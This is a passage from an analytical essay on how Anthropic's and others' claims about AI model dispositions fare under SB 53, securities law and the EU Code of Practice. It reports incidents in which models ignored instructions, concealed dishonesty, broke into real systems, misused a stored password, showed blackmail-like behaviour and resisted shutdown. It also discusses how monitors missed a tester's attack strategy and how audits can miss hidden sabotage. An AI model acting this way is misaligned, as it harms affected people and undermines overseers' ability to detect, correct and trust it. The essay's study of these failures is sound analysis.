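4. Audits and records of real use by Anthropic's staff revealed one worrying pattern. When the model hit an obstacle, it sometimes ignored instructions and took reckless steps to finish the task. Very rarely, in fewer than 2 in a million responses, it was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice.
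5. Either the model has no other dangerous propensities (Anthropic's word for dispositions), or it has some and hid them, or it has some that the assessment did not bring out. Its poor secret-keeping makes hiding unlikely, and the records of real use make it less likely that the assessment missed something important.

Anthropic therefore concluded, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview had no "unknown propensities" that would make it more dangerous in this way. The revision kept the wording of that conclusion but narrowed a different claim. Anthropic expressed confidence in the original *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it could keep risks low, but in the revised introduction it claims only an achievable path to significant improvement on the kinds of failure already found in this model.

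Several of the premises are weaker than the summary suggests, as Anthropic mostly acknowledges. When the company checked its training tasks for incentives to seek power, an early version of Mythos Preview scored them, although staff reviewed every task that scored above 5 out of 100. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error let the software that graded the model's work see the model's private reasoning. That may have taught the model to control what it writes there, which would weaken the evidence that it cannot keep secrets. The assessment itself had also recently failed a test.

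### How much a clean assessment proves

Anthropic's audit had caught all three of the deliberately trained saboteurs described earlier, but it missed the model in the company's most recent exercise of that kind before April. That model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file.

Two other exercises had also gone better. In one, an automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours without human help. In the other, it rated all four models trained with realistic variants of Anthropic's own process as less well aligned than their comparison models. The chance of detecting a tendency evidently depends on how many situations bring it out, and one with a narrow trigger may never appear in a test.

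The value of a clean result depends on that chance. Let *q* be the probability, before the assessment, that the model has a dangerous tendency, and *d* the probability that the assessment would reveal it. If a harmless model always passes, then after a clean result

probability of a dangerous tendency = *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Suppose *q* is 10%. A clean result reduces the probability to about 1% if the assessment would catch nine such tendencies in ten, but only to about 9% if it would catch one in ten. Anthropic's conclusion covers "any unknown propensities", including the kinds for which *d* is low.

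Anthropic responds that a tendency whose trigger never occurs in the company's own use would do no harm there. Its other monitoring also caught the model that the audit missed. This is a fair defence for internal use at one company over a few months. But Anthropic identifies a change in how its staff use the model as the main remaining risk, and readers of a public filing may be using the model in ways the company never tried.

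Anthropic expected its monitoring to produce evidence of most kinds of harmful action the model might attempt. One monitor, in the version then in use, flagged every transcript in a set of artificial examples of scheming, but roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover that strategy for itself, but conceded that its defences relied significantly on "security by obscurity".

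The company also argued that a model that attacked once would probably attack several times, giving the monitors more than one chance to catch it. It calculated that if a model attacks with probability *p* on each of *n* independent opportunities, the probability of exactly one attack is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, and is then only about 37% for large *n*. But at that rate the probability of no attack is also about 37%, and the probability of two or more is only 26%. Of the models that attacked at all, about 58% would have done so just once. Repeat attacks are more likely than a single attack only when the expected number of attacks exceeds about 1.3. The calculation therefore doesn't support the company's claim for rarer attacks, where a monitor would most need a second chance.

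### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means tendencies that conflict with what the developer intended. The report covers the period to 15 July and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

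Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Another firm had set up the test environment wrongly, which left it connected to the internet. In a further incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

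The April update had already disclosed that the main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, and these incidents occurred in evaluations. For about three months, Anthropic could therefore have truthfully written that it had observed no such incident, but this would have been very little evidence that none had occurred.

The August report divides its case into eight claims, which are more carefully framed than the April conclusion, which relied on unknown propensities being absent. Anthropic now argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting the model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from severe misalignment limited to particular contexts is low. The latter could be true even if the model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has found.

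Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" claim: experience with earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models through deliberately bad training, the details of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each makes such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with Joseph Smith's five IQ scores, their combined strength depends on whether their errors are independent. If each line cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of 3, four independent lines would cut them by a factor of 81. If a single problem could undermine all four, such as the model being unexpectedly good at concealment, together they might cut the odds by little more than a factor of 3.

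That possibility is the first of the limitations Anthropic lists. The others are that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly in larger models, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The February report had listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic's August report downgraded a safety rating the company had given itself in February. If the Attorney General challenged a statement like the one about filters, the dispute would probably be about whether the exception applied. That would depend on what the company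 knew when it wrote the statement, and whether a reasonable developer would have checked that the filters were running.

A strict reading of the exception might make companies less forthcoming. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for revealing alarming mistakes it did not have to disclose. SB 53 requires some summaries, but a developer that publishes only short ones risks fewer accusations of falsehood than one that publishes 186 pages.

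### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the first, which it assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to unredacted text. Its most important review for claims about a model's dispositions is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out on 20 October and assessed the August rating.

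Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

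If METR is right, the low risk rating is accurate because the models aren't capable enough to cause serious harm, so it is weak evidence about their dispositions. The rating could become wrong when a more capable model arrives, even if its dispositions are exactly the same. If a company wrote "the risk is low because our model is well aligned," regulators could accept the conclusion for now but should not rely on the reason.

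METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too fast for anyone to manage the consequences. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research very low. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

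Under SB 53, whether a developer's statement about risk is false depends on the actual risk. If it is false, the developer's defence depends on whether the evidence made the statement reasonable at the time. That defence would be weaker if an outside reviewer had found that the developer's report did not support its own conclusion, particularly if the developer then repeated the claim without new evidence.

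The reviewers describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument without testing the models again. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, discloses that in November the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the important gaps, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

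### Claims that something exists and claims that it does not

In its reports, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, which a single genuine transcript can establish. It also concludes that the model has no unknown dangerous propensities. No number of transcripts can fully establish that conclusion, because the next one might contradict it.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
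| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model sabotaged a task" | One genuine transcript and a sound interpretation of it | Proof of forgery, or an innocent explanation |
| "We saw no sabotage in these tests" | Complete records that someone has searched | A case in the records |
| "The model sabotages fewer than 1% of tasks of this kind" | Enough independent runs on a fair sample of tasks, and a known detection rate | A higher rate in a new sample |
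| "The model has no tendency to sabotage" | Coverage of every relevant situation, and good reason to think the model hid nothing | One clear case anywhere |

Most weaknesses in AI testing barely weaken a claim that a behaviour occurred. Even if the judge misses half of all cases, the one it caught is still real. An unrepresentative set of scenarios matters little too, because the claim doesn't depend on the behaviour being common. Each of these faults is serious for a claim that the behaviour is absent, and so is the possibility that the model recognised the test. More testing helps, but as with the clean runs discussed earlier, it only lowers the highest rate of the behaviour that is consistent with the evidence.

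A claim that a behavior occurred still needs some care. Whether a model "covered up" its actions is partly a matter of interpretation, so a filing should describe what the model did as well as what the company calls it. Saying how often a behavior occurs is a different kind of claim. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 2 dishonest responses in a million counts the cases that an automated system found, and that system examined only a sample of some kinds of use. The figure is good evidence that such responses occur, but much weaker evidence that they occur no more often than that.

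Readers are likely to take the statement "we saw no sabotage" to mean "there was no sabotage". SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones. A developer that had not looked for sabotage, or had used a monitor it knew could not detect it, might therefore violate the ban even if its statement was literally true. The developer could avoid this problem by also stating where it looked, how many transcripts it searched, and how often its method catches known examples.

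### Who should do the measuring

SB 53 leaves the measuring to developers. They must publish how far outsiders took part, but the law apparently allows them to involve none. Anthropic uses its own staff and often its own models, and the August report has a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. In-house testers know the training data, see how colleagues use the model every day and can examine its internal workings. But they also work for a company that wants to release its products, and in the experiment on paid forensic experts, a little contact with one side was enough to shift scores.

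In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. The October reviewers had agreed to their terms before Anthropic announced the details, and they expected the terms for later work to be different.

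Gyges (2026) sharply criticised the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, too close to the company and too dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw access. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, so the comparison with bank supervision is poor until Anthropic gives up the power to end the arrangement. The charge of closeness is harder to reconcile with METR's record, since METR has repeatedly published criticisms that Anthropic presumably didn't welcome, though readers can't tell from these what a more distant reviewer would have added.

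Outside auditors are another possible answer, but auditing a company's controls is different from measuring its model's dispositions. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran every assessment its policy requires, recorded the results accurately and reported them to the right people, even if those assessments would miss a model with a hidden trigger. The audits in the earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the same limit, since they were to check whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. Such audits would still be a good way to check whether filters are on or whether a monitoring system covers the tests it should. Anthropic's two most embarrassing disclosures in 2026 both concerned failures of this kind.

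To measure dispositions, evaluators need enough access to design and run good tests of their own. Someone other than the developer should choose the evaluators, and their fee should not depend on the result. The developer should be able to remove trade secrets and dangerous details from their report, but not conclusions. SB 53 has a sensible rule for redactions in the documents it requires. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to outside reviews.

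One evaluator would still provide only one opinion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month, which helps readers compare companies but not evaluators. If two teams assessed the same model without seeing each other's results, the state would learn how much a rating of "low" depends on who gives it. Psychologists had to learn from court records how much psychopathy scores depend on the evaluator, after judges and juries had already relied on those scores.

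## Anthropic's share prospectus

SB 53 limits the penalty for a false statement to $1 million per violation. But a company that makes a false statement when it first sells shares to the public may have to compensate everyone who bought them, even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic faces this risk for its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before its initial public offering (IPO).

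A company uses Form S-1 to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the form is the prospectus, which tells investors about the business, its finances and its risks. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. SEC staff comment on such drafts and may ask for changes, but they do not vouch for the result. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. The SEC releases its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so those on Anthropic's filing will appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

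### Liability under section 11

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. Buyers do not have to prove that the company knew of the error, and most do not have to show that they read the document.

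Directors, the executives who signed and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can be liable too. Unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counted 22 underwriters on the cover. If the prospectus had stated that Claude was honest, each bank would have had good reason to ask how anyone had tested it.

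Damages are the price the investor paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth at the time of the lawsuit or what the investor sold it for earlier. Anthropic and existing holders proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The final offering was 980 million shares at $83, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If news of a false statement cut the price to $63 and everyone who bought in the offering still held their shares, damages could reach $20 × 980 million, or $19.6 billion. Actual damages would probably be much lower, because the company can subtract any part of the fall that it proves had another cause. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed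 in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), and this becomes difficult once other shares are on the market.

In early December the shares were trading about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune. An investor who still held them would therefore have had no damages to claim under section 11.

Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) has courts weigh its probability and the size of its effect. Evidence that Claude often lied about its own work could well be material, since businesses pay for it to work with little supervision. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in its honesty rate probably would not be material.

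### What Anthropic told investors about its models

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its models as getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. The company added that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anyone relying on one of its alignment results should therefore check how old the result is and which model it covers.

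Anthropic also warned investors that progress in AI research done by AI could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Its models already do some of its safety research. Anthropic said misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work", so a fault in a model could damage the tests meant to find it.

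*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed past incidents. AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down, and four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) adds that the sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one of them, an early version of a model kept working on a task that could not be completed. It found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with one another.

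The favourable language is mostly about the company and its aims. In a letter to investors, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against a public goal, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Outside the prospectus, Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which explains how the company wants the model to behave and why.

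This is a sensible way to write a prospectus. Disclosing a model's bad behaviour makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid it, while promising that the model has good character gives them something to sue over.

### Warnings about risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead if the company describes as a possibility something it knows has already happened. The federal appeals court for California and other western states applied this rule to Google's parent company in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021). Google had discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, but Alphabet told investors in its next reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court allowed much of the case to continue. It also allowed much of *In re Facebook* (2023) to continue, where Facebook had warned that outsiders might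 misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it. At least one other federal appeals court has been more reluctant to hold companies liable for the wording of their warnings.

Alphabet and Facebook faced fraud claims, in which investors must prove intent or recklessness. Under section 11, investors would need to show only that the warning was materially misleading.

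Anthropic seems to have drafted with this problem in mind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story about the confidential version, describes blackmail-like behaviour as something the models "could exhibit". According to Mills, the public version says that models have exhibited it. If both paraphrases are accurate, Anthropic changed a statement of possibility to a statement of fact, in line with *Alphabet*.

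The phrase "may decline" is easier to challenge, because Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may already have declined by November. In April, the company had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes complete a hidden task undetected, which earlier models almost never managed. The confidential draft also used the present tense when it described models' possible awareness of testing as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Still, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealment, and a reader can infer that the tests may therefore be less reliable. A court would probably accept that disclosure unless internal records showed a measured decline, such as audits catching fewer of the models deliberately trained to misbehave.

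Rijo reports that Anthropic's amendment of 2 November added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If Anthropic already met that definition when the registration took effect, "imminently" was wrong. Anthropic wrote the definition and holds most of the data, so it would struggle to explain such a mistake. Rijo describes the amendment as mainly an update to the accounts, rather than a response to SEC comments.

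### Aims and vague praise

Courts usually reject claims based on vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because nobody can prove it false and a reasonable investor would not rely on it. In 2017, the same California-based appeals court applied this reasoning in a case against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was allegedly breaking it. The court held that the code was aspirational, meaning that it set out how employees should behave without promising that all of them did.

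Claude's constitution would probably get the same treatment if a company document described it. The constitution asks Claude to avoid even white lies, but a reader learns from this only what Anthropic wants. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit purpose also describe effort rather than results.

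A statement of intent can be false if the company never had the intention. "We train Claude to follow its constitution" is also partly a factual claim about training, which the company's records could contradict.

A company can defend a statement as puffery, meaning praise too vague to support a claim. The law thus rather perversely gives the most protection to the praise that is least informative to investors. The defence can also be expensive even when it works. Goldman Sachs spent more than a decade fighting a class action over statements such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business", before an appeals court decertified the class in 2023. "Our model is honest" might be too vague by the same standard, but an AI company that publishes honesty scores and sells its model as trustworthy could not easily argue that "honest" has no checkable meaning.

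### Opinions and their basis

Most claims about an AI model's dispositions are opinions based on incomplete tests, so the most useful precedent is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued it under section 11.

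The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion or supported it with a false fact. The same is true if it left out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But a company need not reveal every doubt. It could normally leave out one junior lawyer's reservations if six senior colleagues had approved.

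An investor who reads "we believe our model is honest" would likewise assume that someone had tested the model with a method that could detect its lies. A company that knew its judge model missed most lies would have to disclose that.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's statement that it found "no evidence" of attempts to evade oversight. As under SB 53, a poor search could make the statement misleading even if it was literally true. The statement also covers only the models that broke into real systems during tests. If it covered Claude models in general, it would conflict with Anthropic's finding in April that Mythos Preview had, very rarely, tried to make its dishonesty harder to notice.

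### Rewriting "our model is honest"

Suppose an imaginary developer wants to put "our model is honest" in its prospectus. Its lawyers could turn the sentence into an opinion and disclose the basis:

> We believe our model is honest in ordinary use, based mainly on tests that our staff designed and one of our own models scored. The model can often tell when it is being tested, and on rare occasions it has misreported its own mistakes to users.

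Or they could report a measurement:

> In May 2026 we tested version 4.1, at its default settings, in 4,000 conversations, each based on a different scenario. A judge model flagged possible lies, and human reviewers confirmed 12. We counted a lie when the model's written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. In a separate check, the judge caught 160 of 200 known lies.

The measured rate is 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.16% to 0.52% if the conversations are independent. The judge misses about one lie in five, so the developer should divide these figures by 0.8, which gives a best estimate of about 0.4% and a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.7%, before allowing for uncertainty about the judge. The estimate still leaves out lies that don't show in the model's written reasoning.

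| Wording | The developer could be liable if | It would have a good defence if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our model is honest" | a court treats this as a fact and the model proves materially dishonest, whatever the developer believed | the court finds the word too vague |
| Opinion with its basis | its executives did not believe it, one of the supporting facts is wrong, or it left out something serious, such as a failed test | the model proves dishonest, but the developer was sincere and described its evidence fairly |
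| Measured result | a material figure is wrong, even by honest mistake, or the developer chose the most flattering of several tests without saying so | the model lies in situations that the test did not cover and the prospectus did not claim to cover |

As with neutrality claims, the measured version is the easiest to disprove, but the developer can check it against its own logs before filing. The opinion covers the broader question that investors care about, which is a good reason to print both, with the measurement as part of the basis for the opinion.

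A forecast such as "we expect future models to be as honest" would need similar care. Congress gave companies special protection for forward-looking statements in 1995, but excluded statements made in IPOs.

The developer could also name an outside evaluator as the source of the figures. If experts agree to be named as having prepared or certified part of a registration statement, Section 11 makes them liable for that part unless they investigated it reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. An evaluator would arguably count as an expert, and the liability would give it a strong reason to be careful. But a small non-profit such as METR might well refuse the risk for a company selling $81 billion of shares.

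### Whether the prospectus is frank

Mills calls Anthropic's filing "unusually candid". Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Length alone is weak evidence of candour, since lawyers add warnings to protect their clients, and much of the text covers ordinary business risks. The specific disclosures are better evidence. Almazora notes that Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month to improve its protections against theft, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating it over matters including product safety.

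Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic considerably played down the danger of AI. He objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. The wording supports him, since Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others that AI could threaten humanity, without saying who in the company was concerned or how likely they thought that was.

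Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, estimated a chance above 10% that AI could kill humans within a decade, according to the Straits Times. The State of AI, a news site, predicted before the public filing that such statements would put Anthropic in a difficult position. Using its staff's terms would give opposing lawyers a document conceding that its main product might be catastrophic, but if it played the risk down, its own head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting it. Anthropic evidently saw part of the problem, since it warned, in a passage Chakravorti quotes, that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

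Under *Omnicare*, omitting a chief executive's estimate is much harder to justify than omitting a junior lawyer's doubts, and Amodei had to sign the registration statement. A 10% chance of losing the whole investment would also be material by any ordinary calculation. But the estimates were already public, they concern AI in general rather than Claude, and nobody can test them the way they could test an honesty rate. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). A lawsuit over the missing numbers would therefore probably fail, and investors could bring one only if they survived whatever caused their loss.

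The two readings are compatible. Anthropic was frank about particular incidents and the limits of its tests, but much less frank about how likely its leaders think the worst outcomes are. The incidents and limits are more useful for judging Claude's dispositions because they come from observing models, while the leaders' estimates of the likelihood of extinction are personal judgements about the future of AI as a whole.

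## Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic's prospectus is public, but in the European Union a developer gives the fullest account of its model's tendencies privately to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. This account is called a Safety and Security Model Report, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out its contents. The code goes further than the American rules in describing how well a developer should test its model, but it gives no figure for how precise the results must be.

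### Legal standing

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack, but it gives little detail on how to do so.

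Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risk. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. By August 2025, the companies that had signed the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

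A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show some other way that it does. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those alternatives, so it has some influence over providers that did not sign it.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for providers that meet formal European standards, although Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) says that the Code creates one. The AI Office could therefore find a signatory's evaluations inadequate even if the signatory had followed the Code.

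### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model itself (Article 92), request corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

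To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently, so, as in California, a company that was sincere but careless has no defence. Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information under Article 91. A model report sent under the Code may not count as an answer to such a request, but the AI Office can formally ask for the same information. If the provider then repeated a misleading claim about its model's honesty, it could be fined for that answer.

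The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

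The European Commission's recent guidance focuses more on who should manage and evaluate risk than on how precise the results should be. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers which people inside a company should answer for systemic risk. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, proposes a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and notes that the AI Office's views may change. A workshop in January 2027 will discuss evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents. One question in the Commission's *Call for participants* is whether a report should state if redacted material affects its conclusions. Such a statement would have helped readers of METR's November report on Anthropic.

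The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 staff, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Code's lead drafters had supported a unit of 100. The same report identifies a legal difficulty. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and OpenAI models were in a restricted test environment in July when they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

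Much of the clearest evidence of misconduct by models in 2026 came from tests of this kind, so the exemption could delay when a regulator learns of a dangerous tendency. The delay should not be permanent, because the report on a released model must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks.

### What a model report contains

A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market, although the office may allow it up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The provider may redact only what national security law requires. The report includes

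- a description of the model's capabilities and propensities, and a specification of how the provider intends it to behave, including its system prompt;
- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margin used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail;
- all relevant evaluation results, an account of how the provider ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each;
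- any available reports by independent evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
- information about changes that affect the risks more widely, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

Under the first item, a model report must contain a statement of how the developer wants the model to behave (the equivalent of Claude's constitution) and a description of how the model tends to behave, so an official can compare the two.

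The random samples let officials see what a test looked like, but five are far too few to check a rate. If a model lies in 1% of transcripts, the chance that five random transcripts include a lie is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Officials would need 299 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a lie. The Code does let them ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples.

Providers must update the report when they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model's propensities have changed materially. For their most capable models, they must generally send a new version every six months. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

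### The propensities on the list

The Code lists ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights;
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to "hallucinate" (state invented things as fact), produce misinformation or obscure sources;
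- discriminatory bias;
- lack of performance reliability;
- lawlessness, meaning a lack of reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have, or for the legally protected interests of those affected;
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking";
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems.

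Developers routinely test for some of these, such as hallucination and bias. Others appear only when a model has something to gain, so testers need to stage situations like those used to test for sabotage. "Performance reliability" uses "reliability" in a different sense, presumably whether the model does its job consistently.

The Code doesn't list honesty by name, but its glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others". It gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The definition depends on the effect and doesn't mention intent, so a model that confidently repeated a common medical error could count as deceptive, though most people would call it mistaken. A provider that reported that its model does not deceive would have to say whether it was using this definition or a narrower one.

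A provider does not have to score each propensity. It must define the tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable in terms of capabilities, and it "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A company could therefore argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, without relying on the model's propensities. METR accepted Anthropic's low risk rating in October mainly on an argument of this kind.

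### What the Code means by rigour

Evaluations for the full risk assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The last column of the table compares each part with its nearest equivalent in psychological testing.

| Part | Meaning in the Code | Examples of how to show it | Nearest equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
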